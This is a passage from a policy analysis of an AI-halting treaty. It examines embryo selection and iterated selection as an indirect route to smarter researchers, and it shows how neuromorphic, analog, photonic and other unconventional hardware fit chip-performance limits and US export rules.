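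The two best-known estimates use almost the same model but genetic scores of very different accuracy. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, which is what a nearly perfect score might achieve. As the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is the 50 per cent case in the table. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing score, of the kind parents could have bought in 2019. It explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. When the team paired genomes at random to simulate embryos, the best of ten gained about 3 points and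 the best of five about 2.5.

An average gain guarantees little for any one family. Karavani and colleagues also considered a more favourable case, in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variation and the parents' own traits account for the rest of the inherited part. Average parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106. But 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would score below the population average. The team also checked height scores against 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them.

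The formula also leaves out some practical losses. Partners tend to resemble each other, which leaves less variation among their embryos. If the chosen embryo fails to implant, the couple has to use one with a lower score.

### How accurate the scores are now

Genetic scores for intelligence have improved a good deal since 2014, when the best explained 1 or 2 per cent of the variation. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ?* reports an analysis of nine independent samples, with 452,864 participants in total. The scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with IQ, and so explained about 6 per cent of the variation. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* reports a study in which the university's researchers merged several scores and followed more than 10,000 people from the age of two to 26. The combined score explained about 12 per cent of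 the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood. For the best of ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 4 IQ points if the score explains 6 per cent of the variation, and 5.7 if it explains 12 per cent.

Both results are probably too high for this purpose, because they come from comparing people from different families. Parents who carry variants associated with education may also own more books and live near better schools, which benefits their children, so a score built on such data partly reflects the effect of the home. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only the effect of the DNA matters when choosing among them.

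Comparing siblings provides a fairer test. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins and tested how well the difference between two twins' polygenic scores predicted the difference in their results. Scores for cognitive traits usually predict less well in such a test, and the gain from selection falls in proportion to the correlation. If the correlation fell by 30 per cent, for example, a gain of 5.7 points would become 4. In King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, the researchers play this problem down for most purposes because differences between families matter to people's lives, but they say that embryo selection is the case in which prediction within families is relevant. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points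 out that scores also work best for people whose ancestry resembles that of the participants in the study used to build them.

A company has reported better results. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a British health database, and on 736 pairs of American children. Among the British siblings, the score had a correlation of 0.36 with results on a reasoning test that takes a few minutes. Such a short test measures intelligence badly. After a standard correction for this error, the researchers estimated the correlation with underlying ability at about 0.45 across both groups. That implies a gain of 7.3 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, or 5.5 from choosing among five. But the company sells a product based on the score and hasn't published how to build it, so outsiders can't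 check its accuracy.

On this evidence, a couple with ten embryos could expect selection to add 3 to 7 IQ points, and most couples have fewer than ten. The ceiling for scores that use only common variants isn't much higher. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6 points for the best of ten, and Branwen's more favourable *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9. All these figures come from models, because no group of selected children is old enough to be tested yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic scores alone.

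### Editing many variants

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce, while editing could create combinations that neither parent could pass on. *Embryo Editing* explains that editing also wouldn't require many embryos. A clinic could edit only the embryo it meant to implant, and if the pregnancy failed, another edited embryo would have nearly the same advantage.

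Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect IQ equally, each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common, and together they account for half the variation in IQ. Each helpful copy would then add 0.15 points, so 100 correct edits would add 15 points. That is more than anyone could expect to gain by choosing among ten embryos with a perfect genetic score.

Nobody can safely make a hundred edits in a human embryo. Each cut risks damaging DNA elsewhere, and some cells may end up edited while others don't. Researchers also don't know which variants to change. A polygenic score relies on markers, which are often variants that have no effect themselves but sit close to ones that do, and are usually inherited with them. Such markers work well enough for selecting embryos, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing only such a marker would have no effect.

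### Breeding in the laboratory

Repeated selection, which the literature calls iterated embryo selection, could go further than a single choice without any editing. Shulman first described it in 2009. The method has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a group of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
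4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

Shulman and Bostrom allowed up to six months for the eggs and sperm to mature, so a laboratory could complete five generations in about two and a half years. If it kept the best of ten embryos in each round, and the gains added up, five rounds would yield about 26 IQ points with a score that explained 10 per cent of the variation, and about 58 points with one that explained half. The true gains would be smaller because selection reduces genetic variation, and because the reshuffling of DNA in each generation gradually weakens the correlation between the markers and the variants they stand for.

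The main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice this way, but no human child appears to have been born from such cells. Parents might also dislike the result. A laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them and more closely related to one another.

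### Beyond the range of living people

Some people forecast very large gains in intelligence from repeated selection and mass editing. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's suggestion that genetic technology could produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. In the invented example above, an average person carries 10,000 of the 20,000 possible helpful copies, so gaining the other 10,000 would add 1,500 IQ points.

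That number shows that the supply of genetic variation would not run out soon, but it is not a forecast, because it does not show whether a brain could use that variation. An IQ score ranks a person within a population. A score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average, or about one person in 76 billion, which is more than nine times the number of people alive. No test can measure intelligence at that level, because there is nobody to calibrate it on, and a score of 1,600 has no agreed meaning.

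Polygenic scores add up the effects of genetic variants as if each were independent of the others. This works well for ordinary people, who all have a mixture of helpful and unhelpful versions, but it may fail for a person with nearly all the helpful ones, whom nobody has observed. Two variants that each speed up the same process might help separately but cause epilepsy together. Head size, blood supply and energy could each limit intelligence long before the genetic variation ran out.

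Plant and animal breeding provides the best evidence that large changes are possible. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, breeders raised the oil content of maize from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent over a hundred generations, far outside the original range. Breeders have changed chickens just as much, but many of the fast-growing birds have weak legs and hearts. Breeders can discard failures and try again, but it would be unethical to do this with children. A gain of 20 or 30 IQ points seems plausible if the technology works, since many living people are that far above average, but any prediction of intelligence beyond that of the smartest people in history is a guess.

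### Twenty-five years of warning

A child selected as an embryo today would start doing research in about 25 years, so this route has the longest and most predictable lead time of any. Repeated selection adds two or three years of laboratory work, once somebody has learned how to make the eggs and sperm. A careful programme would then wait for the first children to grow up healthy before creating many more. Even a reckless programme that skipped this wait would need its children to grow up before they could do research.

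A treaty body that needs two or three years to find and stop a project could therefore watch this one for two decades. It could also look for the egg donors, surrogate mothers and teachers the programme would need. A government might hide a few hundred children from the public, but some of the people who had met them would probably know about the programme.

Enhancing adults would remove most of this warning. Some researchers hope to edit genes in the brains of living adults, who could return to work within months. The editing would have to reach billions of neurons, make many changes in each, and target genes that still matter after the brain has finished growing. Many of the variants linked to intelligence may act before birth. Adult editing is remote, but a blocker should watch it more closely than embryo selection because its lead time could be much shorter.

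### Could enhanced people be a superintelligence?

Bostrom allows that enhanced people might become a weak form of superintelligence without machines. A reader of *SRG 4* points out that one person would struggle to meet his definition because it covers nearly every field. Someone far cleverer than John von Neumann might master any subject faster than its experts, but would lack the time and memory to master them all. A large group of such people could come closer by dividing the subjects between them, but they would still think at the speed of neurons, and nobody could copy them.

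Another reader adapts the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a machine smarter than its designers builds a better machine, and so on. An ultraintelligent person could likewise design even better people. But each round would take about 25 years, which gives everyone else plenty of time to respond.

Enhanced people matter to a blocker mainly because they might speed up work on AI or brain emulation. Embryo selection at its present strength would barely help. If one child in a hundred came from the best of ten embryos, chosen with a score that explained 10 per cent of the variation in IQ, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by about 1.6 per cent. Even a score that explained half the variation would raise it by only about 4 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects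 over the next 50 years, and much larger ones if eggs and sperm made from stem cells became available.

Repeated selection could produce something new, such as a thousand people who each matched the best scientist of a generation. They might shorten a direct route enough to defeat its safeguards, and an indirect route belongs in the mandate when it could do that. They would be most dangerous where progress depends on insight rather than equipment, as it might in the search for a learning method that runs on a few chips. Their intelligence would help less with building a large cluster of chips, which takes money and years however clever its owners are.

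### The purpose of a pause, or another danger

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years before he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024. He set it up to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos (Mother Jones, 2026). In a funding appeal for the project, he writes that aligning a general AI is probably far too hard for the present generation of humans. He thinks the only hope is to delay AI until smarter people can solve the problem, and he wants those people to exist as soon as possible. In Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he argues that the world must stop developing general AI and should stigmatise it the way it stigmatises experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky has also argued publicly for halting AI development and then enhancing human intelligence.

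This argument suggests how a blocking mandate could end. If today's researchers can't build up the record of success that Scher and colleagues require before lifting their halt, smarter researchers might be the only alternative to a treaty that either lasts for ever or fails. *New cause area*, another appeal for this kind of work, concedes that most methods of enhancement look unpromising but favours reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to let parents choose their children's genes.

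*FAQ*, an article in favour of reprogenetics, says a very common objection is that general AI seems likely to arrive within a decade or two, before children selected today would be old enough to help. This objection is strong if AI development continues, but much weaker under a halt that lasts for decades. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* adds that reprogenetics may take longer than AI but does not pose a comparable risk of killing everyone.

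MIRI was once unsure whether repeated selection would improve the odds of getting a friendly AI first. Its *New Paper* (2013) called repeated selection perhaps the only way to enhance people, apart from brain emulation, that was strong enough to change those odds. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up AI in general more than the friendly kind, because ordinary AI research is easier to divide among many people working at once. A mandate would make most AI research illegal, which would give an ambitious young scientist more reason to work on safety. It would not stop the few who chose to break the law, and enhancement would make them more capable too.

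Other critics fear that enhancement would create a ruling group. Current embryo selection is unlikely to do so, since ordinary siblings already differ by about 12 IQ points on average. Repeated selection could produce much larger differences. It would also favour large programmes, because most of the cost goes into developing the first successful embryos and could then be spread over thousands of children. A government or a very rich family could afford that long before most parents could. It might also control the children's upbringing, and their high intelligence would not guarantee that they used their power well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls repeated selection "in vitro eugenics" in the abstract quoted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

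Benson-Tilsen's project has acknowledged that success could be dangerous, and its *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses* links to a separate list of perils. The project would address unequal access by making the technology safe and widely available. A treaty that drove the technology underground would have the opposite effect, because only the rich and the governments that ignored the treaty could still get it.

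### What closing the route would mean

A ban on selecting embryos for intelligence would be hard to separate from ordinary medicine. *Foretelling the Future* notes that doctors widely accept tests for missing or extra chromosomes and for single-gene diseases, and *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021) reports that many parents already use IVF to avoid passing on harmful variants. A clinic that reads an embryo's whole genome to look for disease also collects the data needed to predict IQ. Parents could send that data to a company abroad, then tell the clinic which embryo they wanted. To stop them, inspectors would have to control what people may learn about their own embryos and question their reasons for choosing one. This would severely intrude on reproductive freedom to prevent a gain of perhaps 3 to 7 IQ points.

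A ban on eggs and sperm from stem cells would stop repeated selection, which can't work without them. It would also take away a possible treatment for infertility and a way to study inherited diseases, one of the purposes Sparrow lists. A narrower rule could permit one laboratory generation, so that an infertile couple could have a child, but forbid a second before a birth. This would prevent rapid breeding while preserving most of the medical uses.

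According to Mother Jones, every developed country prohibits or heavily restricts heritable editing, which makes genetic changes that children pass on. In the United States, a budget rule that Congress first passed in 2015 keeps regulators from considering applications for trials. Such rules have kept heritable editing out of normal medicine, and no approved genetic therapy uses it.

Rules against editing embryos haven't prevented every attempt. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born later. He had ignored official guidelines, and the authorities learned of the work too late to prevent the births. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

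These rules have already failed by the standard that Scher and colleagues set for superintelligence, under which a single exception is a failure. Enhancement does not need so strict a standard. If a secret laboratory broke the rules, the resulting baby would take two decades to grow up, which would give the authorities time to find the people responsible and stop them from creating a thousand more. A blocker could therefore rely on imperfect national laws, provided that they cover the right technique. Current laws may not, because repeated selection does not directly change any gene, so a country that forbids only editing embryos could leave the most powerful form of enhancement legal.

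## Neuromorphic and analog hardware

A chip-based mandate can also give the wrong rating to machines that are plainly computers. The MIRI draft rates hardware by how fast it multiplies digital numbers, because GPUs spend most of their time doing that when training AI. Engineers are developing hardware that works in other ways: chips that imitate nerve cells, arrays that multiply with electric currents or light, circuits that compute with random noise, and living neurons grown on electrodes. Most of these projects aim to save electricity. None has trained a leading AI model, and several of the devices can only run models trained elsewhere.

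### Chips that imitate neurons

An ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor. A neuromorphic chip keeps its memory beside its processing units, which behave like simple neurons. Each unit holds a running total and adds a weight to it whenever another unit sends it a spike. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a spike and resets the total. A unit that receives no spikes does almost no work. If 2 per cent of the units send a spike at each step, the chip does roughly 2 per cent of the additions that a GPU would do for a network of the same size.

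Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip, is the best-known neuromorphic chip. In 2024 Intel built 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to Intel, Hala Point has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, draws at most 2,600 watts, and performs up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second on conventional neural networks. A human brain has roughly 800 times as many synapses. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced a machine with more than 2 billion artificial neurons.

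SpiNNaker2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has about 150 small general-purpose processors, which run programs that imitate neurons. A SpiNNaker2 machine that Sandia received in 2025 has about 175,000 processors and can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons.

Spiking chips are poorly suited to training. The standard training method needs errors to change smoothly as weights change, but a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Researchers usually get round this by replacing the sudden jump between not firing and firing with a smooth curve, training the network on GPUs, and copying the result to the spiking chip. They have trained networks on Loihi itself, but only for small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences used hundreds of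 GPUs to train SpikingBrain, a spike-based language model with 7 billion parameters.

Running a language model is easier. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters to the chip. Most of the model's weights can take only three values (one positive, one negative and zero), so the program can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The team ran one block of the model on one chip and estimated the whole model's performance from tests on a 32-chip system. The version prepared for Loihi averaged about 40 per cent on six standard language tests, where guessing would average about 33 per cent.

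| Hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Tokens read per second | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 32-chip system | 41.5 | 0.4 joules | 6,632 | 3.7 millijoules |
| H100, same model | 13.5 | 9.8 joules | 84,600 | 0.9 millijoules |
| H100, ordinary transformer | 20.9 | 8.2 joules | 60,500 | 3.8 millijoules |

These figures are for texts of 16,000 tokens. Loihi has a large lead when the model writes, but this is probably due more to the H100 sitting mostly idle than to Loihi's own merits. Writing 21 tokens a second with such a small model takes about 15 billion operations a second, less than 1/60,000 of what the H100 can do. The H100 also handled only one text at a time in the test, whereas in a data centre it would write for many users at once. Abreu and colleagues chose this setting because they have small devices such as voice assistants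 in mind. Against a 15-watt NVIDIA computer made for such devices, they found a smaller advantage, up to three times the speed for about half the energy.

The reading figures matter more to a blocker because a chip reading a long text processes many tokens at once, as it does in training. In the reading test, the H100 ran the same model almost thirteen times as fast as Loihi and used a quarter of the energy. So even if Loihi could train language models, this test gives no reason to expect it to do so with less energy than a GPU.

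Spiking chips do better at simulating nervous systems. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared Loihi 2 with NEURON, a widely used simulation program, running on a small NVIDIA computer. Loihi ran the largest model of the worm's nervous system 1,211 times as fast and used less than a two-thousandth of the energy. It drew a little over half as much power, so nearly all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. Loihi took less than 6 per cent longer to run the largest model than the smallest. A simulator written for large GPUs would be a harder test for Loihi than NEURON on a small computer. An emulation of the worm also still lacks measurements that faster hardware can't supply.

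IBM's NorthPole chip, from 2023, takes only its layout from the brain. It is digital, with memory spread among its 256 cores, and it doesn't use spikes. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced about 28,000 tokens a second across all users while drawing 672 watts. That makes the chip useful for serving small models, but IBM designed it only to run networks, not to train them. Each chip also holds only about 200 megabytes, so a leading model would need thousands of them.

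### Multiplying with currents and light

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. To multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, the chip applies the numbers to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage, which performs the multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a column add up, which performs the addition. The current out of column j is

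I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_nj V_n

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij the conductance where row i meets column j. The whole matrix multiplication takes one step, however large the array, and the weights never move.

The savings are smaller in practice because most of the computer around the array is digital. Converters turn numbers into voltages for the array and turn the resulting currents back into numbers, and they can use more energy than the array. The devices are also imprecise, because their conductances vary from one to the next and drift over time, so the same input can give slightly different answers on different days.

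An IBM chip reported in 2023 stores 4.2 million weights in 64 arrays of 256 by 256 cells. The cells are made of phase-change material, which conducts better as more of it crystallises. The chip performs about 63 trillion operations a second on roughly 6.5 watts, with 8-bit inputs and outputs, and it recognised images almost as accurately as software. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill 160,000 such chips. In the same year, another IBM team spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five larger chips. IBM researchers have since retrained language models of up to about 4 billion parameters to tolerate analog errors, but tested them in simulation.

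Analog arrays could in principle train networks too, since a chip can send signals backwards through the same devices to work out how each weight should change. Making those changes is difficult because training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts millions of times, while the weight stored in a phase-change device changes in uneven jumps, more easily in one direction than the other, and the device eventually wears out. Researchers have trained small networks this way, but they train larger ones on GPUs and write the finished weights into the array once.

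Photonic chips multiply by passing light through components that dim it or shift its phase, and light detectors add up the results. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published in *Nature* its tests of a photonic processor. It ran image-recognition and language networks, and a program that played Atari games, at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. Per watt, that is about three-fifths of an H100's peak. Light is hard to store, so the processor relied on conventional electronics, with some 50 billion transistors, for memory and control. The team had trained the networks elsewhere.

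### Noise and living cells

A thermodynamic chip uses random noise to compute. Some AI programs need enormous numbers of random draws, for example to generate pictures, and a digital computer has to calculate each one. A circuit whose output flickers naturally between 0 and 1 produces draws with almost no calculation. Engineers connect many such circuits so that each one influences its neighbours, set the strength of the connections, and let the system settle. Its states then follow the probabilities the program needs.

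The peer-reviewed hardware is tiny. In 2025 Normal Computing, an American start-up, described a machine that used eight connected cells to draw random samples and invert 8 by 8 matrices. Extropic, another start-up, estimated in the same year that its design could generate small pictures of clothes using about a ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU would need. That figure comes from the company's own model of a chip it had not yet built at that scale, and the task is one of the easiest in image generation. Extropic's researchers trained the image model on GPUs. Noise might also help with training, because some methods need random draws to work out how to adjust the weights, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

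The Australian company Cortical Labs grows human neurons on a plate of electrodes. In 2022 its researchers connected about 800,000 human and mouse neurons to the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received unpredictable stimulation after a miss and a regular signal after a hit. Within five minutes the rallies became somewhat longer. In 2025 the company began selling a boxed version of the system for about $35,000. It says the box can keep cells alive for up to six months.

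Living neurons are the one exception to the rule that training happens elsewhere, because they can learn without a GPU. But nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, and the learning is lost when the cells die. No one has trained living neurons to use language. The culture trained to play Pong had about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain and no brain-like structure. Without blood vessels, the cells in the middle of a larger piece of tissue starve.

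### What the limits make of such chips

The MIRI draft rates a chip by its Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 15,840. The limit for an unmonitored cluster is sixteen times that, or 253,440. The earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same formula.

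Applied to the makers' own figures, the formula gives these ratings.

| Hardware | Peak operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 20,000 trillion, 8-bit | 160,000 | 10.1 |
| NorthPole, one chip | 200 trillion, 8-bit | 1,600 | 0.1 |
| IBM's 64-array analog chip | 63 trillion, 8-bit | 505 | 0.03 |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 65.5 trillion, 16-bit | 1,048 | 0.07 |

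Hala Point, Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, would fall below the limit, so its owner could run it without inspection. That seems harmless for now, because even at its peak rate the machine would need 19 months to perform the 10^24 operations that the draft forbids in a training run, and nobody knows how to train a large model on it.

The formula may still understate what a spiking machine can do, because it counts operations as if the chip performed all of them, while a spiking chip gains its advantage by skipping most. If a network worked well with 2 per cent of its neurons active, and the chip did not slow down, Hala Point could do the work of about 500 H100s while being rated as equal to ten. A chip built only to add would strictly have no multiply-accumulate rate, yet addition is nearly all that the language model on Loihi requires.

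Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of a chip matter, such as its memory, but consider operations per second more important. This is reasonable for GPUs, which all have roughly similar designs, but less so for hardware whose makers have given up raw speed to avoid moving data.

### One analog array

Analog hardware raises a more basic problem, because its numbers have no bit length. Suppose an array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications every 100 nanoseconds. That is 10 trillion a second, so M is 10 and the TPP is 20 × b.

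The value of b depends on what the inspector looks at. Some designs feed in each number one bit at a time, which suggests that b is 1. Others use an 8-bit or 16-bit converter. The inspector could instead measure how accurate the answers are. If noise leaves only 16 distinguishable levels, the answers carry 4 bits of information.

| What the inspector counts | b | TPP of one array | Arrays allowed without monitoring |
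|---|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | 1 | 20 | 12,672 |
| Accuracy of the answers | 4 | 80 | 3,168 |
| An 8-bit converter | 8 | 160 | 1,584 |
| A 16-bit converter | 16 | 320 | 792 |

Each array stores a million weights, so the unmonitored allowance could range from 0.8 billion to 12.7 billion weights. If the voltages come straight from a microphone or another analog array, there is no converter, and only the accuracy test gives a result.

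The training limits make matters worse because they count operations differently. The draft uses either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in whatever format the chip uses, whichever is higher. This is a sensible precaution on a digital chip, because a developer can't halve the official size of a training run by switching to shorter numbers. On the analog array, every multiplication and addition would presumably count as one operation, whatever its accuracy. The 12,672 arrays in the top row would then perform 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second and pass the prohibited total in 46 days. The 792 arrays in the bottom row would take two years, about as long as the largest H100 cluster allowed under the cluster limit. The choice of b therefore determines whether the two limits are consistent.

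"Equivalent" operations are even harder to define for a thermodynamic chip. The fair measure is the fewest operations a digital computer would need to get equally good results. That number can differ for every task, and it changes whenever someone improves the digital method. Counting the operations needed to simulate every electron in the circuit would give a figure far above 10^24, but so would simulating every molecule in a cup of tea, so such a count doesn't measure useful computation.

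A coalition could settle some of this in a technical annex, for instance by fixing b at 8 for all analog hardware. It would have to do so in advance, because the technical body's emergency power doesn't cover rating formulas.

### The wording of American export rules

American export controls have used the same rating since before the treaty drafts existed, and their wording shows how a working law treats unusual chips. As of the Commerce Department's correction of February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the main entry, 3A090, covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" whose TPP is 4,800 or more.

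On a plain reading, the entry leaves out the analog circuits that do most of an analog chip's computation. The chip usually has some digital circuits for control, but an exporter could rate those alone and get a very low number. A note to the entry complicates this reading, because it lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips covered. Those names also fit digital chips such as NorthPole, so the note doesn't clearly extend the entry to analog ones. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are digital and fall under the entry if they are fast enough.

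The wording appears to have survived several revisions. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) relaxed the policy on selling some chips to China but took its definition of TPP from the notes to 3A090. Customs and Border Protection applies a tariff that starts from the same rating and covers chips rated between 14,000 and 17,500. In November 2026 the government extended its controls to companies that rent computing power abroad. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes the rule as covering items under 3A090 and a related entry for computers.

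The loophole matters little at present. Even when rated generously, IBM's analog chip has about a tenth of the TPP that triggers the main control. Removing the word "digital" would be easy, but the TPP formula would still require a bit length.

### Older factories

The MIRI draft defines an advanced computer chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or better, and AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. "28-nanometre" is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing technology introduced around 2011, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. A chip made on a 40-nanometre process is therefore not an AI chip under the draft, however capable it is.

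This is a sensible cutoff for digital chips, since older ones are too slow and power-hungry to compete. The best neuromorphic and analog chips also fall on the advanced side of it. Intel makes Loihi 2 on a much newer process, and IBM's phase-change chips are made at 14 nanometres, NorthPole at 12 and SpiNNaker2 at 22. But analog circuits gain less than digital ones from smaller transistors, and some memory devices are easier to add to an older process. NeuRRAM, a 2022 research chip with 3 million analog memory cells, was made at 130 nanometres. The start-up Mythic has sold a 40-nanometre analog chip, and Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2, which imitates neurons with analog circuits, is made at 65 nanometres.

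A cluster of such chips might still be covered. The draft's limit applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues say they want monitoring for any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI. On that reading, the chips' age doesn't matter. But the parts of the draft that track production and sales are about AI chips, so inspectors might not learn of the cluster until it was already running.

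American law has a similar gap. Some of its thresholds depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only area made with non-planar transistors, which most manufacturers adopted after the 28-nanometre generation. A chip made entirely on an older process has no such area, so only the flat TPP threshold of 4,800 clearly applies to it.

Moving the line to 130 nanometres would close the gap, but it would require far more inspection than the draft envisages. Unlike leading AI chips, older chips come from a great many plants around the world, which supply the makers of cars, washing machines and medical devices. Inspecting them all would prevent very little at present, because holding a network of 100 billion weights would take more than 30,000 NeuRRAM chips.

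### Testing chips instead of rating them

Instead of relying on a formula, inspectors could give every new kind of hardware a fixed set of tasks, such as training a small network to a given accuracy and running a standard language model, and record how many H100s would be needed to do them equally fast. They would not need to know how many bits an analog current contains. The rule in the Federal Register already requires an independent American laboratory to test whether chips bound for China perform as the exporter claims. The laboratory picks a sample from each batch and must have no financial ties to the companies involved.

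Loihi's results show how much the choice of task would matter. The 32-chip system matched three H100s running the same language model at writing long texts, but only 0.08 of an H100 at reading them. It would count as 0.28 of an H100 by its share of Hala Point's TPP. A cautious inspector would use the highest score, and so would count a machine the size of Hala Point as more than 100 H100s because of the task at which H100s are least efficient. Counting only training tasks would be fairer, since the draft limits training. Most of the hardware in this section would then score zero, which is roughly right today.

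But reference tasks come from existing AI. A chip that was poor at all of them might be very good at an unpublished method, and its designers would have no reason to tell the inspectors. The inspectors would need to revise the tasks often and also keep some physical limit, such as the number of stored weights, in case the tasks missed such a chip.

The supply chain would also help them. Nearly all these chips come from the same few companies that make conventional ones, and a start-up with a new design still has to send it to a plant. American export rules already make use of this dependence. A plant or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090 unless the company can show otherwise, for example because the designer is approved or the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule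 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule narrows the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

The approach puts the burden of proof on the maker and doesn't depend on how the chip computes. But its transistor count would need adjusting for analog chips, because standard on-chip digital memory uses 48 transistors to hold an 8-bit weight, while an analog flash cell can hold a comparable weight in one. Living neurons don't need the supply chain at all, because the plate of electrodes is simple to make and a laboratory can grow the cells.

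### Electricity and heat

Low power use could also make undeclared data centres harder to find. Scher and colleagues include electricity monitoring and thermal imaging among the ways to detect them. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. If new hardware did the same work for a hundredth of the energy, the site would draw only as much power as 1,000 H100s, and the same team is unsure that intelligence services would notice a data centre of that size.

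The machines built so far fall far short of that. The draft rates Hala Point at about 2.7 times the performance per watt of an H100, and IBM's analog chip at 3.4 times. A secret site with the performance of 100,000 H100s would still use at least 20 megawatts. GPUs are also improving, so some of the advantage may be gone by the time anyone could build such a site.

Larger power savings are possible, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. A mandate meant to last for decades shouldn't rely on electricity use alone to detect AI hardware. The MIRI draft also uses sales records, inspections and whistleblowers, none of which depend on how much power a chip draws. If efficient hardware spread, enforcement would have to rely more on these methods, and inspectors would want to count chips at the factory instead of looking for buildings that give off heat.

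### A separate route, or cheaper hardware?

Most of this hardware is best understood as a cheaper way to follow other routes. A spiking chip or an analog array needs a trained network, a brain-inspired algorithm or an emulation to run, and an ordinary computer could run any of these more slowly or at greater cost. By synapse count, a human emulation would fit on about 800 Hala Points drawing 2 megawatts in total, but no one has such an emulation. The hardware would shorten the last stage of the emulation route but not the harder stages before it.

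Unusual hardware could still matter, because researchers tend to pursue the ideas that run well on the machines they have. Neural networks made slow progress until GPUs made it practical to train large ones. A method based on spikes or noise might run badly on a GPU but very well on the right chip, in which case the chip would be the important discovery. A blocking mandate would encourage the search for such methods, because unusual hardware would be one of the few kinds of fast computing that inspectors didn't already control.

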